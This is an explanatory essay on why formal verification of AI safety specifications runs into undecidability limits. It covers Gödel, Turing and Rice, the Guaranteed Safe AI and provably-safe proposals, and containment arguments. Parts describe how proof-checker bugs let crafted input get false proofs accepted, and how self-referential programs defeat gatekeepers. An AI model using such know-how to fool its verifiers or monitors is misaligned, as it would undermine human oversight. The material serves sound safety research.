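# Decidability limits on proving that an AI system meets its specification

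## What does it mean to prove that an AI design meets a specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that hardware or software meets a precisely written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it, with a great deal of labour, to prove properties of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. Unlike a test, which shows how a system behaved on one occasion, a proof covers every input and every moment of operation. Over the past decade, several research groups have proposed holding AI systems to this standard, at least where a failure could be very damaging.

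Ideally, a computer could take a formal description of an AI system, a formal set of facts about the world and a statement of what the system must never do, and work out whether the system complies. There are three obstacles. First, for some classes of question, no algorithm exists that always stops with the right answer. Second, for other classes an algorithm exists but would take too long to run, and this is the only obstacle that faster computers help with. Third, the computer sometimes finds a valid proof whose premises do not describe the world.

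### The question as entailment

The knowledge base K is a set of statements in a formal logic that serve as premises about the world, the hardware and the system's surroundings. D is the description of the design, and the specification S is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. K and D together *entail* S, written K ∪ D ⊨ S, when S is true in every situation in which all the statements of K and D are true.

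Engineers have divided the problem along similar lines for decades. In 1997, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated requirements, specifications and domain knowledge for ordinary software. For AI, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. With some tools, a "yes" comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a simple program can check. Real verifiers also need a third output, "unknown", for the cases they cannot settle.

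An infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, makes a small example.

- D1: The pump never delivers more than 5 ml an hour.
- D2: The pump runs for at most 2 hours.
- K1: Each ml of the fluid contains 2 mg of the drug.
- K2: The patient gets the drug from this pump and from nowhere else.
- K3: The volume delivered is at most the top rate multiplied by the running time.
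- S: The patient never gets more than 20 mg.

K also includes the ordinary arithmetic that the proof uses. The proof itself is short:

1. From D1, D2 and K3, the pump delivers at most 5 × 2 = 10 ml.
2. From line 1 and K1, the fluid it delivers contains at most 10 × 2 = 20 mg of the drug.
3. From line 2 and K2, the patient gets at most 20 mg, which is S.

This pump contains no AI. If a trained neural network chose the delivery rate, the question would have the same form, but D would have to describe the network, and we would have to prove D1 instead of assuming it.

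### Logic, proof and the search for a contradiction

First-order logic is one of the most common languages for writing such premises. It has names for objects and symbols for properties, relations and functions. It also has the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and two quantifiers, "for every object" and "there is an object". "First-order" means that the quantifiers range only over objects, not over their properties. D1 becomes "for every time t, if the pump is running at t, then its rate at t is at most 5".

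*Automated Reasoning in First-Order Logic* (Baumgartner, 2013) uses the standard example that Socrates is human and all humans are mortal. These premises entail that Socrates is mortal. They entail neither that Apollo is mortal nor that he is immortal, since nothing in them settles whether Apollo is human. Removing D2 from the pump example likewise leaves S unsettled. The pump could run for three hours and deliver 30 mg, so the remaining premises no longer entail S. But a nurse might switch the pump off after an hour, so they do not entail that S is false.

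Entailment is a claim about all possible situations, and there are usually infinitely many, so nobody can establish it by checking each one. A proof can establish it with a finite list of statements, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the rules preserve truth, logicians call them sound, and the premises entail every statement that has a proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that, under the standard rules of first-order logic, every statement the premises entail also has a proof.

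Many automated provers look for that proof by adding the negation of S to the premises and trying to derive a contradiction. If K, D and not-S cannot all be true together, then S is true whenever K and D are, which is what entailment means. For the pump, suppose the patient gets more than 20 mg. By K2, all of it came from the pump, so by K1 the pump delivered more than 10 ml. But D1, D2 and K3 imply that it delivered at most 10 ml, which is a contradiction.

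The most popular rule for this kind of search is resolution, which infers "p or r" from "p or q" and "not-q or r". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) works through an example in which everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. To prove that something is R, the prover assumes that nothing is. Any object a is then not R, so it is not P, so it must be Q, which makes it R and contradicts the assumption. A program that combines every pair of statements reaches the contradiction on line 21, after deriving "a is R" six times. A program that always works from its latest result needs eight lines. Research problems require thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, and much of the skill in building a prover lies in keeping it from making unnecessary derivations.

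Such a search can end when the program finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of time or memory. A verifier's three outputs correspond roughly to these endings. "Proved" means that K and D entail S. "Violated" means that the program has found a situation in which K and D hold and S fails. The program reports "unknown" in all other cases.

The pump proof handles time with one multiplication, but software that runs step by step and reacts to inputs needs a further idea. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the safety of a program as the statement that, for every input x and every number of steps s, running the program on x for s steps produces no violation. Each passed test confirms one instance of that statement, and no finite number of instances proves it. A proof usually relies on an *invariant*, which is a property that holds in every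 starting state, is preserved by every step of the program, and rules out a violation.

Suppose the pump's controller wakes once a minute, releases at most 1/12 ml each time, and stops for good after the 120th minute. A suitable invariant is that after n minutes the pump has released at most n/12 ml, and n is at most 120. The invariant holds at the start, when n is 0 and the pump has released nothing. Each further minute adds 1 to n and at most 1/12 ml to the volume, so the volume stays within n/12 ml, and the stopping rule keeps n within 120. By induction, these checks of the starting state and a single step prove that the invariant holds throughout every possible run. The pump can therefore release at most 120/12 ml, which is 10 ml, or 20 mg of the drug, so it cannot deliver an overdose.

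### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking a candidate only requires confirming that each line follows. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also note that splitting a goal in two can greatly reduce the search. If finding a proof of length n means searching about 2ⁿ candidates, then finding two separate proofs of length 20 means searching about 2 million candidates in total, while finding one of length 40 means searching about a trillion.

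This asymmetry makes untrusted help usable. Kang and Kim stress that the checker judges each candidate proof correctly whatever method produced it, so using a language model that generates mostly wrong proofs does not make the result less reliable.

The checker itself must be correct, and even small checkers have had faults. In July 2026 Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, fixed a bug in its kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects proofs. A malicious program could exploit the bug to get a proof of "False" accepted, and every statement follows from "False". An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one that has since been fixed. A later Lean release closed three more ways to get such a proof accepted, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. All three required deliberately constructed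 input.

The checker is one part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. Kang and Kim name four conditions. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, and its theory must be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. The formal definitions must capture what people mean by "safe", and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. A proof of safety assumes all four conditions without establishing any of them. For example, if a pharmacist fills the pump with fluid at 4 mg per ml, the proof above remains valid, but the patient may get 40 mg.

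### Decidable, sound, complete

A class of questions is *decidable* when some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no. It is *semi-decidable* when some algorithm confirms every yes in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. First-order entailment is semi-decidable. A program can generate all the proofs from K and D in order of length, and because every entailed statement has a proof, the program will eventually find one for S if S follows. If S does not follow, the program may never stop, and while it runs, an observer cannot tell whether there is no proof or the program has not reached it yet. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide entailment for first-order logic as a whole.

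A *sound* verifier never returns "proved" for a system that violates the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A *complete* verifier settles every case in its class, given enough time.

"Complete" also has a separate use, for sets of premises. A *complete theory* settles every statement of its language one way or the other. The pump premises are not complete in this sense, since they leave open whether the patient gets more than 10 mg. They entail S all the same, so a knowledge base can support a proof of safety without being a full description of the world. (Gödel's 1929 result goes by the name of the completeness theorem, and there the word applies to the rules of proof.)

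### Proposals to treat AI this way

*Provably Safe Systems* is the more sweeping of the two main proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only as *proof-carrying code*, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. George Necula developed the idea in the 1990s. The hardware would not run anything else. They extend the principle to physical actions with "provable contracts", secure devices that check whether an action complies with a formal rule before allowing it. A DNA synthesis machine, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety. AI systems could write the code and the proofs but never the proof checker, and people would control the specifications, with AI assistance.

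Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings seem to them too messy to verify easily. In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms during training. AI systems then re-express those algorithms as code, either by writing it directly or by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs.

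They claim that this is the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that whatever is true in all models has a proof, and from the fact that real computers have only finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find. They also accept that some guarantees will have to be probabilistic, and list as a research problem developing proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below a stated limit.

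The other proposal is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia and others set out in 2024. It has three components, each with a scale of strength.

| Component | Role | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | Describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; plays the part of K | No model; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | No model needed, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
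| Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | Describes mathematically which effects are acceptable; the counterpart of S | None | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | Produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

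Between the extremes of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a formally verified simplification of the laws of physics. On their scale for verifiers, standardised tests reach only level 2. They count a guarantee as strong from level 8 upward, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space of possible cases it has covered after a finite time.

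The framework therefore accepts a proof that failure is impossible, a proof that the probability of failure stays below some bound, or a proof that the system will converge on meeting its specification as it gets more data or computation. The calculation can also include uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps relative to the model, then the specification holds in reality for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and about 37% for 10,000.

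Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the framework does not depend on how developers build the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it, because verifying the output is enough. In one worked example, a language model translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the Rust program is equivalent to the C program and free of listed kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. The language model can remain a black box, because the proof is about the Rust code. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an approach of this kind is necessary for safety and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

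Both proposals have had some uptake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, which covers both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. The British research agency ARIA has run a programme on the subject since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's director, Nora Ammann, explains that it began with the hope of building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on that less likely. ARIA has shifted £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof, and is concentrating first on cybersecurity. The plan still relies on AI systems to search for certificates, which a small trusted program can verify with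 far less computation than it takes to find them. As that search grows, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to audit.

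## What do the undecidability theorems rule out?

Both proposals depend on a search for proofs. Between 1931 and 1953, logicians proved four theorems that limit any such search. They concern halting, first-order entailment, arithmetic, and the behaviour of programs in general. Each shows that no single method or theory can correctly settle every question in some infinite class. A single question is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. A class is undecidable if every method fails on at least one question in it, and that question may involve a program that nobody would write in practice.

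### Halting and printing

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops when it runs on a given input. No algorithm gives the correct answer for every program and input. This theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory.

The usual proof, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) present it in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, supposes that some subroutine H decides halting and uses it to build a program q. Given the code of any program p, q uses H to check whether p would halt on its own code. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q stops. When q runs on its own code, it therefore halts exactly when H outputs that it does not, so H is wrong about q.

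Halting is still semi-decidable, because running a program that halts will eventually confirm that it does. Running forever is not even semi-decidable. If an algorithm could confirm every case of it, a computer could run that algorithm alongside the program itself and decide the halting problem. Some endless runs are easy to recognise because the program returns to an earlier state and so repeats the same loop. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the difficulty lies with programs that run forever without repeating themselves.

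Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, but Hamkins and Nenu found no halting problem there. Turing's machines print the digits of a number and are designed to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. The central result of Turing (1936) is that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will keep printing digits forever. This result is closer to the needs of verification than the halting theorem is. Printing digits forever is an "always eventually" requirement, meaning that however many digits have appeared, another must follow.

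Turing showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol, say 0. If printing 0 stands for a forbidden action, this is the question of whether a machine obeys a "never" rule. It is also essentially the halting problem, because anyone can alter a program to print a symbol it never otherwise prints just before it stops, and the altered program prints that symbol exactly when the original halts.

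### Entailment

Turing addressed the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"). David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a mechanical method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. By the completeness theorem, this is equivalent to determining whether given premises entail a given statement, which is the general form of the question K ∪ D ⊨ S.

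For any machine M, Turing's proof uses first-order premises that describe the blank starting tape and how each instruction changes the tape, the machine's position and its internal state. The conclusion is that 0 appears on the tape at some step. If M prints 0, the conclusion can be proved from the premises by deriving the state of the tape after each step until 0 appears. Conversely, if the conclusion can be proved, M prints 0, because the premises are true of M and the rules of inference preserve truth. The premises therefore entail the conclusion exactly when M prints 0. An algorithm that decided entailment could be used to decide whether any given machine ever prints 0, which no algorithm can do.

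A search for a proof may therefore run forever when S does not follow, and no method stops with the right answer for every K, D and S.

In Turing's construction, if the machine M ever prints 0, which is the bad outcome, a proof that it does so is guaranteed to exist. The reassuring statement that M never prints 0 can be true without following from the premises.

### Truths that a knowledge base leaves unproved

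Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem explains how that can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it with J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement. Any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statement of its own language neither provable nor refutable. "Formal system" here means that a program can recognise the axioms and check the proofs, and so can list every theorem. Even very weak arithmetic is enough, such as seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication.

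Either the unsettled statement or its negation is true of the ordinary numbers, so there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. Gödel's method produces such an unsettled statement mechanically from the system's definition, and the statement has the form "every number n has property P". Kang and Kim express a program's safety in the same form, with the numbers standing for inputs and steps.

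A weaker version of the theorem follows from the undecidability of halting. Suppose that K contains enough arithmetic and that everything it proves about programs is true. If K also proved, for every program that runs forever, that it does, a computer could decide halting by running the program while listing the theorems of K, until either the program stopped or a proof appeared that it never would. Since no algorithm decides halting, some program runs forever without any proof of this from K. The same argument works with "performs the forbidden action" in place of "halts". So for any such K there is a safe program whose safety does not follow from K, even with the program's full code as a premise, and a search for a proof of its safety from K will fail however long it runs.

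Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's. Gödel showed that some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof in a given system, while Turing showed that no general method determines which statements have a proof. Turing also connected the two results, observing that if every statement had either a proof or a disproof, a machine could list all the proofs until one or the other appeared, which would solve the Entscheidungsproblem.

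The incompleteness theorem also bears on Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that a safety property with no proof must have some way to fail. They rely on the completeness theorem, which guarantees only that if a property can't be proved from a set of premises, some logically possible situation satisfies those premises but not the property. For a program that can run without limit, that situation may include "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the violation may occur at a step numbered by one of them. No actual run reaches such a step, so no adversary can exploit the violation. Tegmark and Omohundro also appeal to the finite number of states in real computers, and their conclusion depends on that finiteness.

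A statement is unprovable only relative to a particular formal system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often misread Gödel's theorem as showing that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. Anyone can make an unprovable truth provable by adding it as an axiom, but the enlarged system still has enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply, so it has unprovable truths of its own. The same holds for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than sufficient for ordinary mathematics. Some weaker theories, such as the arithmetic of addition alone, have no unprovable truths.

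### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended undecidability from halting to a broad class of program properties. In the modern wording of Harvey Mudd College's *Rice's Theorem*, no functional and nontrivial property of Turing machines is decidable. A property is functional if it depends only on what the machine computes, not on how it is written. It is nontrivial if at least one machine has it and at least one lacks it. "Accepts the string 00011" is functional and nontrivial, so it is undecidable. "Has a reject state" is trivial because every machine has one.

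The proof assumes that a program that never answers lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let g be a program that has the property. Given any machine M and input w, one can write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like g. If M halts on w, the new program computes what g computes, so it has the property. If M does not halt on w, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

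Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI models. They assume that what people want has already been specified as a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". Even then, for any nontrivial judge, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model satisfies the judge on every input. They emphasize that this result concerns arbitrary models, and argue for building models with guarantees from the start.

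Rice's theorem allows a verifier to accept arbitrary programs, always stop and never give a wrong verdict, provided it sometimes returns "unknown" as a third output. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text. For example, reading the code is enough to decide whether it contains a particular instruction, though the answer may reveal little about what the program does.

### From halting to harm

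Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) brought this argument to wide attention in AI safety with *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider the "harming problem", which is to determine whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans. Their proof takes four steps.

1. Take any machine T and any input I for it.
2. Write a program that runs T on I in isolation and, if that run ever finishes, carries out a specific harmful action.
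3. Since the isolated run harms nobody, this program harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. A method that solved the harming problem for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the same program in two lines of code and traces the core of the argument to Rice. A program that rings a bell when T halts is just as hard to predict, so the argument is not specific to harm. The program in the proof need not be intelligent either. The proof assumes that a harmful action is available as a single, precisely defined instruction, so the result does not come from vagueness in the word "harm".

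Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that stops a program from acting when it would harm humans and otherwise lets it run. They conclude from the theorem that total containment is impossible in principle, assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They add that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, which they think makes it unusable for superintelligence. They also argue from Rice's theorem that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. In practice, they expect any check for harm to have, at best, an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero.

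The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support all of these conclusions. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can have an error rate of zero, though it will leave some harmless programs undecided. CSER objects more broadly that the theorem concerns a procedure for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable.

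### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

In the four-step proof, safe and unsafe programs differ because running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the harm it causes. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out, for three kinds of rule, whether finite evidence can confirm that a program follows the rule or that it breaks it.

The theorems concern a gatekeeper who reads a program's code, may run it for as long as necessary, and must decide whether to admit it. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitting programs and one for forbidding them. Each rulebook is a finitely described procedure that takes a program and a candidate certificate and always stops with a yes or no. A rulebook covers a program if some certificate for it passes the check. A certificate can be any finite object, including a proof in a formal theory,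 so the results apply to proof-based verifiers as well as tests.

A rulebook can describe a set of programs exactly when the set is semi-decidable, which Pérez-Acle calls *confirmable*. Given a rulebook, a computer can confirm that a program is in the set by trying every possible certificate in turn. Conversely, if a procedure accepts exactly the programs in the set, the number of steps it takes to accept a program can serve as that program's certificate. If the programs that satisfy a rule and the programs that violate it both had exact rulebooks, a computer could decide the rule by searching for both kinds of certificate at once.

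The first of the three rules is that a program never performs a forbidden action. The second is confidentiality, which requires a program that receives one secret bit to publish the same full sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1. An observer sees the published values but not their timing, and cannot tell whether a silent program has stopped or is still running. The third rule is that the program eventually answers every request, with no deadline.

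A violation of a "never" rule can be confirmed. The certificate is the number of steps the program takes to reach the forbidden action, and checking it means running the program for that many steps. For each of the other five categories, Pérez-Acle shows how to turn any machine M and input w into a program that belongs to the category exactly when M never halts on w.

| Category | The program built from M and w | If M does halt |
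|---|---|---|
| Never performs the forbidden action | Simulates M on w and performs the action if M halts | It performs the action |
| Keeps the secret | Simulates M on w and publishes the secret bit if M halts | It leaks the bit |
| Leaks the secret | Publishes 0 if the bit is 0; if the bit is 1, publishes 0 only once M has halted | Both outputs are 0, so nothing leaks |
| Answers every request | On request number n, simulates M for n steps; loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise answers | It fails to answer every request from some number on |
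| Leaves some request unanswered | On any request, simulates M and answers if M halts | It answers every request |

A rulebook that covered exactly the programs in one of these categories would confirm that M never halts on w whenever that is true, which is impossible. So a gatekeeper enforcing a "never" rule can eventually catch every violation but cannot clear every safe program. For confidentiality and for eventual answers, no rulebook can confirm all the compliant programs or all the violating ones.

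The rules also differ in logical form. The "never" rule requires one unbounded check that, for every step t, nothing bad has happened by t. The "answers every request" rule requires that for every request n there is a step t by which the answer has arrived, so each of infinitely many requests needs its own unbounded search. Turing's question of whether a machine keeps printing digits forever has this second form, and Hamkins and Nenu note that it is strictly harder than the halting problem. Pérez-Acle proved that an imaginary device that answered every halting question could decide the "never" rule but not the other two. The confidentiality result depends on what the observer can see, and an observer who could time the output would pose a different problem.

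In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, an uncontrived program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is an open problem. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every feasible test passes, but a sound certificate of safety would amount to a proof of the conjecture. The infusion pump from the earlier example is also under a "never" rule, but a simple invariant was enough to prove that it never delivers an overdose. The theorem allows proofs for any number of particular programs, but it rules out a single set of rules that could prove every safe program safe.

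### What a finite record can settle

The three rules fail for the same reason, which Pérez-Acle turns into an exact test. It applies to any rule that judges a program by its visible behaviour, meaning the forbidden actions, published values and answers it produces on each input, in order. A *finite record* lists finitely many such events on finitely many inputs. One side of a rule is confirmable if and only if a computer can list a set of finite records such that a program belongs to that side exactly when its behaviour begins with one of those records.

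A confirmable category therefore meets two conditions. A program in it can never leave by doing more, and some finite part of the program's behaviour is enough to show that it belongs. "Has performed the forbidden action" meets both, since nothing the program does afterwards can undo the action. "Never performs it" fails the first, because a program that has not yet performed the action may do so at the next step. "Answers every request" fails the second, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

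The property "leaks the secret" is not confirmable, because it fails the first condition. A program that publishes 1 when the secret bit is 0, and nothing when the bit is 1, leaks the bit. If it later publishes 1 in the second case too, the two outputs match and there is no leak. An observer who has seen only one of the two outputs cannot tell whether the program leaks or has yet to publish the other.

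Every rule of this kind must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever and never visibly does anything. Every other program does at least as much as this silent one, so by the test, if the silent program's side were confirmable, all programs would belong to it. Hence, if a rule permits some programs and forbids others, its two sides cannot both be confirmable. This resembles Rice's theorem, but it also covers things a program does while running, such as publishing a file, that are not part of the function it computes.

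### The safe program that a rulebook must omit

A permissive rulebook for a "never" rule can still be sound, meaning that it covers only safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, from any such rulebook, a safe program that it omits. Call the program q. It works through all possible certificates, checking for each whether the rulebook would accept it as proof that q itself is safe. If q finds one, it performs the forbidden action. (A theorem of Kleene's guarantees that a program can obtain its own code in this way.)

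If the rulebook certified q, then q would eventually find the certificate and perform the forbidden action. The rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound. So no certificate for q exists, and q is safe because it searches forever and never performs the forbidden action.

The omitted program q is also small. If the rulebook's checking procedure is n bits long, q is about n bits plus a constant that does not depend on the rulebook, because q consists of that procedure and a fixed wrapper. In Pérez-Acle's implementation, the wrapper was just under 950 characters. A longer rulebook can cover more programs, but it too omits a safe program of roughly its own size. Adding q to the list by hand produces a new rulebook that omits another safe program, much as adding Gödel's unprovable statement to a theory produces a theory with another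 unprovable statement. Every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, someone could append them and obtain an exact list, which cannot exist. Similar constructions work for the other four categories in the table.

Melo and colleagues use a related construction against a verifier that always gives a verdict. In their version, a model runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Pérez-Acle's q defeats a verifier with weaker requirements, which may never reach a verdict on some programs and only has to avoid certifying unsafe ones.

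The argument above proves that q is safe, but it assumes that the rulebook is sound, a premise the rulebook itself lacks. Similarly, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which is closely related, extends this limit to systems that reason about their own proofs.

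### Writing requirements that evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle concludes from these results that anyone who wants evidence to certify a requirement should phrase it so that the program complies by doing something visible. For example, the program might perform some action before any write, publish a signed attestation before acting, or call an audit routine on a particular input. Once the program has done this, a finite record establishes that it complied, and nothing it does later can change that. Requirements of the form "never" or "for every input, eventually" have no such record in general.

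Whether a requirement can be confirmed depends on its exact wording. "The program makes a log entry, and does so before it writes anything" can be confirmed by observing the run up to the log entry. "The program never writes without having logged first" sounds almost identical, but the silent program complies with it, so no rulebook can cover every program that complies. A finite record covers only finitely many inputs, so evidence can confirm the first requirement for a stated list of inputs but not, in general, for all possible inputs.

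Even in its confirmable form, the requirement is much weaker than what most people want from a safety guarantee, since a program can log an entry and then write something disastrous. Someone who needs a guarantee that an unrestricted program will never take a forbidden action has to accept a verifier that rejects some safe programs, limit how long programs may run, or block the action when a program attempts it.

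## Do the theorems bind for one particular AI system?

The undecidability theorems concern infinite classes of programs, but a developer usually wants a guarantee about one system. Many arguments about AI safety implicitly apply the theorems to a single system. The theorems show that every verifier fails on some program, but not that there is a single program on which every verifier fails.

For a single system, a program that prints a fixed answer may happen to be right, but it gives no reason to believe that answer. Verifying the system depends on whether K and D entail S and whether anyone can find the proof.

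CSER makes this point against Alfonseca and colleagues with a comparison from mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and that programmers can write code that is easier to verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so predicting the machine would require predicting arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that the tasks people care about don't require it to. But it concedes that even a system that is predictable in principle can surprise its makers, because complex programs have unintended consequences.

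Even a system that runs arbitrary programs may be provably safe. Suppose it runs whatever code it receives inside an interpreter that has no instruction for the forbidden action. A proof that the interpreter never performs the action covers all of that code, whether or not the code halts. If the interpreter can perform the action, however, no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will trigger the action. This problem contains infinitely many questions, one for each program, even though they all concern the same system.

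If a system can run any program, no algorithm can work out what it will do on every input, but the answer to a particular question about the system may still be provable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper from April 2026, does not make this distinction. It argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

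### A safe program that nobody can certify

The program q, which searches for its own certificate of safety, is safe, but the rulebook it was built against cannot certify it. A proof from stronger premises can still show that q is safe. For every safe program, some K proves it safe, even if only by including the premise "this program is safe". An added premise supports the claim of safety only to the extent that there are reasons to believe the premise.

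A single program can be hard to verify even without self-reference. The Goldbach program, for example, is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle still described the conjecture as open in November 2026, so nobody knows whether the program is safe. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every test. A control program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed the same kind of test at step 1,001.

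If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a finite calculation will eventually show it, but if it is true, the axioms of ordinary arithmetic may not be enough to prove it. A proof that those axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture would establish that the program is safe, because any counterexample could be checked by calculation and the axioms would then refute the conjecture. That proof of safety would rest on stronger premises than ordinary arithmetic.

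### Real computers are finite

The halting problem is undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory. A computer with m bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs without outside input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps and then repeat the same cycle forever, so if it has not performed the forbidden action by then, it never will. If it receives input, a verifier can explore every state that some input could lead to, of which there are at most 2ᵐ.

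For real hardware, then, a checking algorithm always exists, and the obstacle is the computing resources it needs. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. One with a kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Melo and colleagues add that checking a finite computer in this way takes a much bigger computer, and checking the bigger computer takes an even bigger one.

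However, a verifier can sometimes prove a property of a finite machine without searching every state. Proving the invariant for the pump's controller took two short checks, which would have been no longer if the controller had a gigabyte of memory. A verifier could eventually find the answer for any finite system, but whether it can do so quickly depends on how the system is built.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that any fixed finite system is decidable but argues that this does not help with advanced AI. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can confirm every first-order statement that is true in all finite structures. For any machine M, one can write a first-order statement that describes a complete run of M, from first step to halt, as a finite table. Some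 finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when M halts. Its negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever, which no algorithm can confirm in general.

This matters for AI only if a guarantee has to cover finite configurations of every size. Gumbau Mezquita thinks it does, because a system that modifies itself might end up in any of them. A developer with one machine of known size doesn't need such a broad guarantee. Someone designing a protocol for any number of cooperating agents might need one, but the theorem doesn't rule out a proof by induction for that particular design.

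### What a time limit buys

Many real gatekeepers care only about a limited run. Pérez-Acle considers whether a program performs the forbidden action within its first T steps. This question is decidable because anyone can run the program for T steps and see. The budget theorem shows that no exact checker, meaning one that always gives a correct yes-or-no answer, can be much faster than this in the worst case.

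The proof takes any exact checker C and builds a program d to use against it.

1. Without any visible action, d runs C on d's own code with the limit T.
2. If C answers "permitted", d immediately performs the forbidden action.
3. If C answers "forbidden", d does nothing more.

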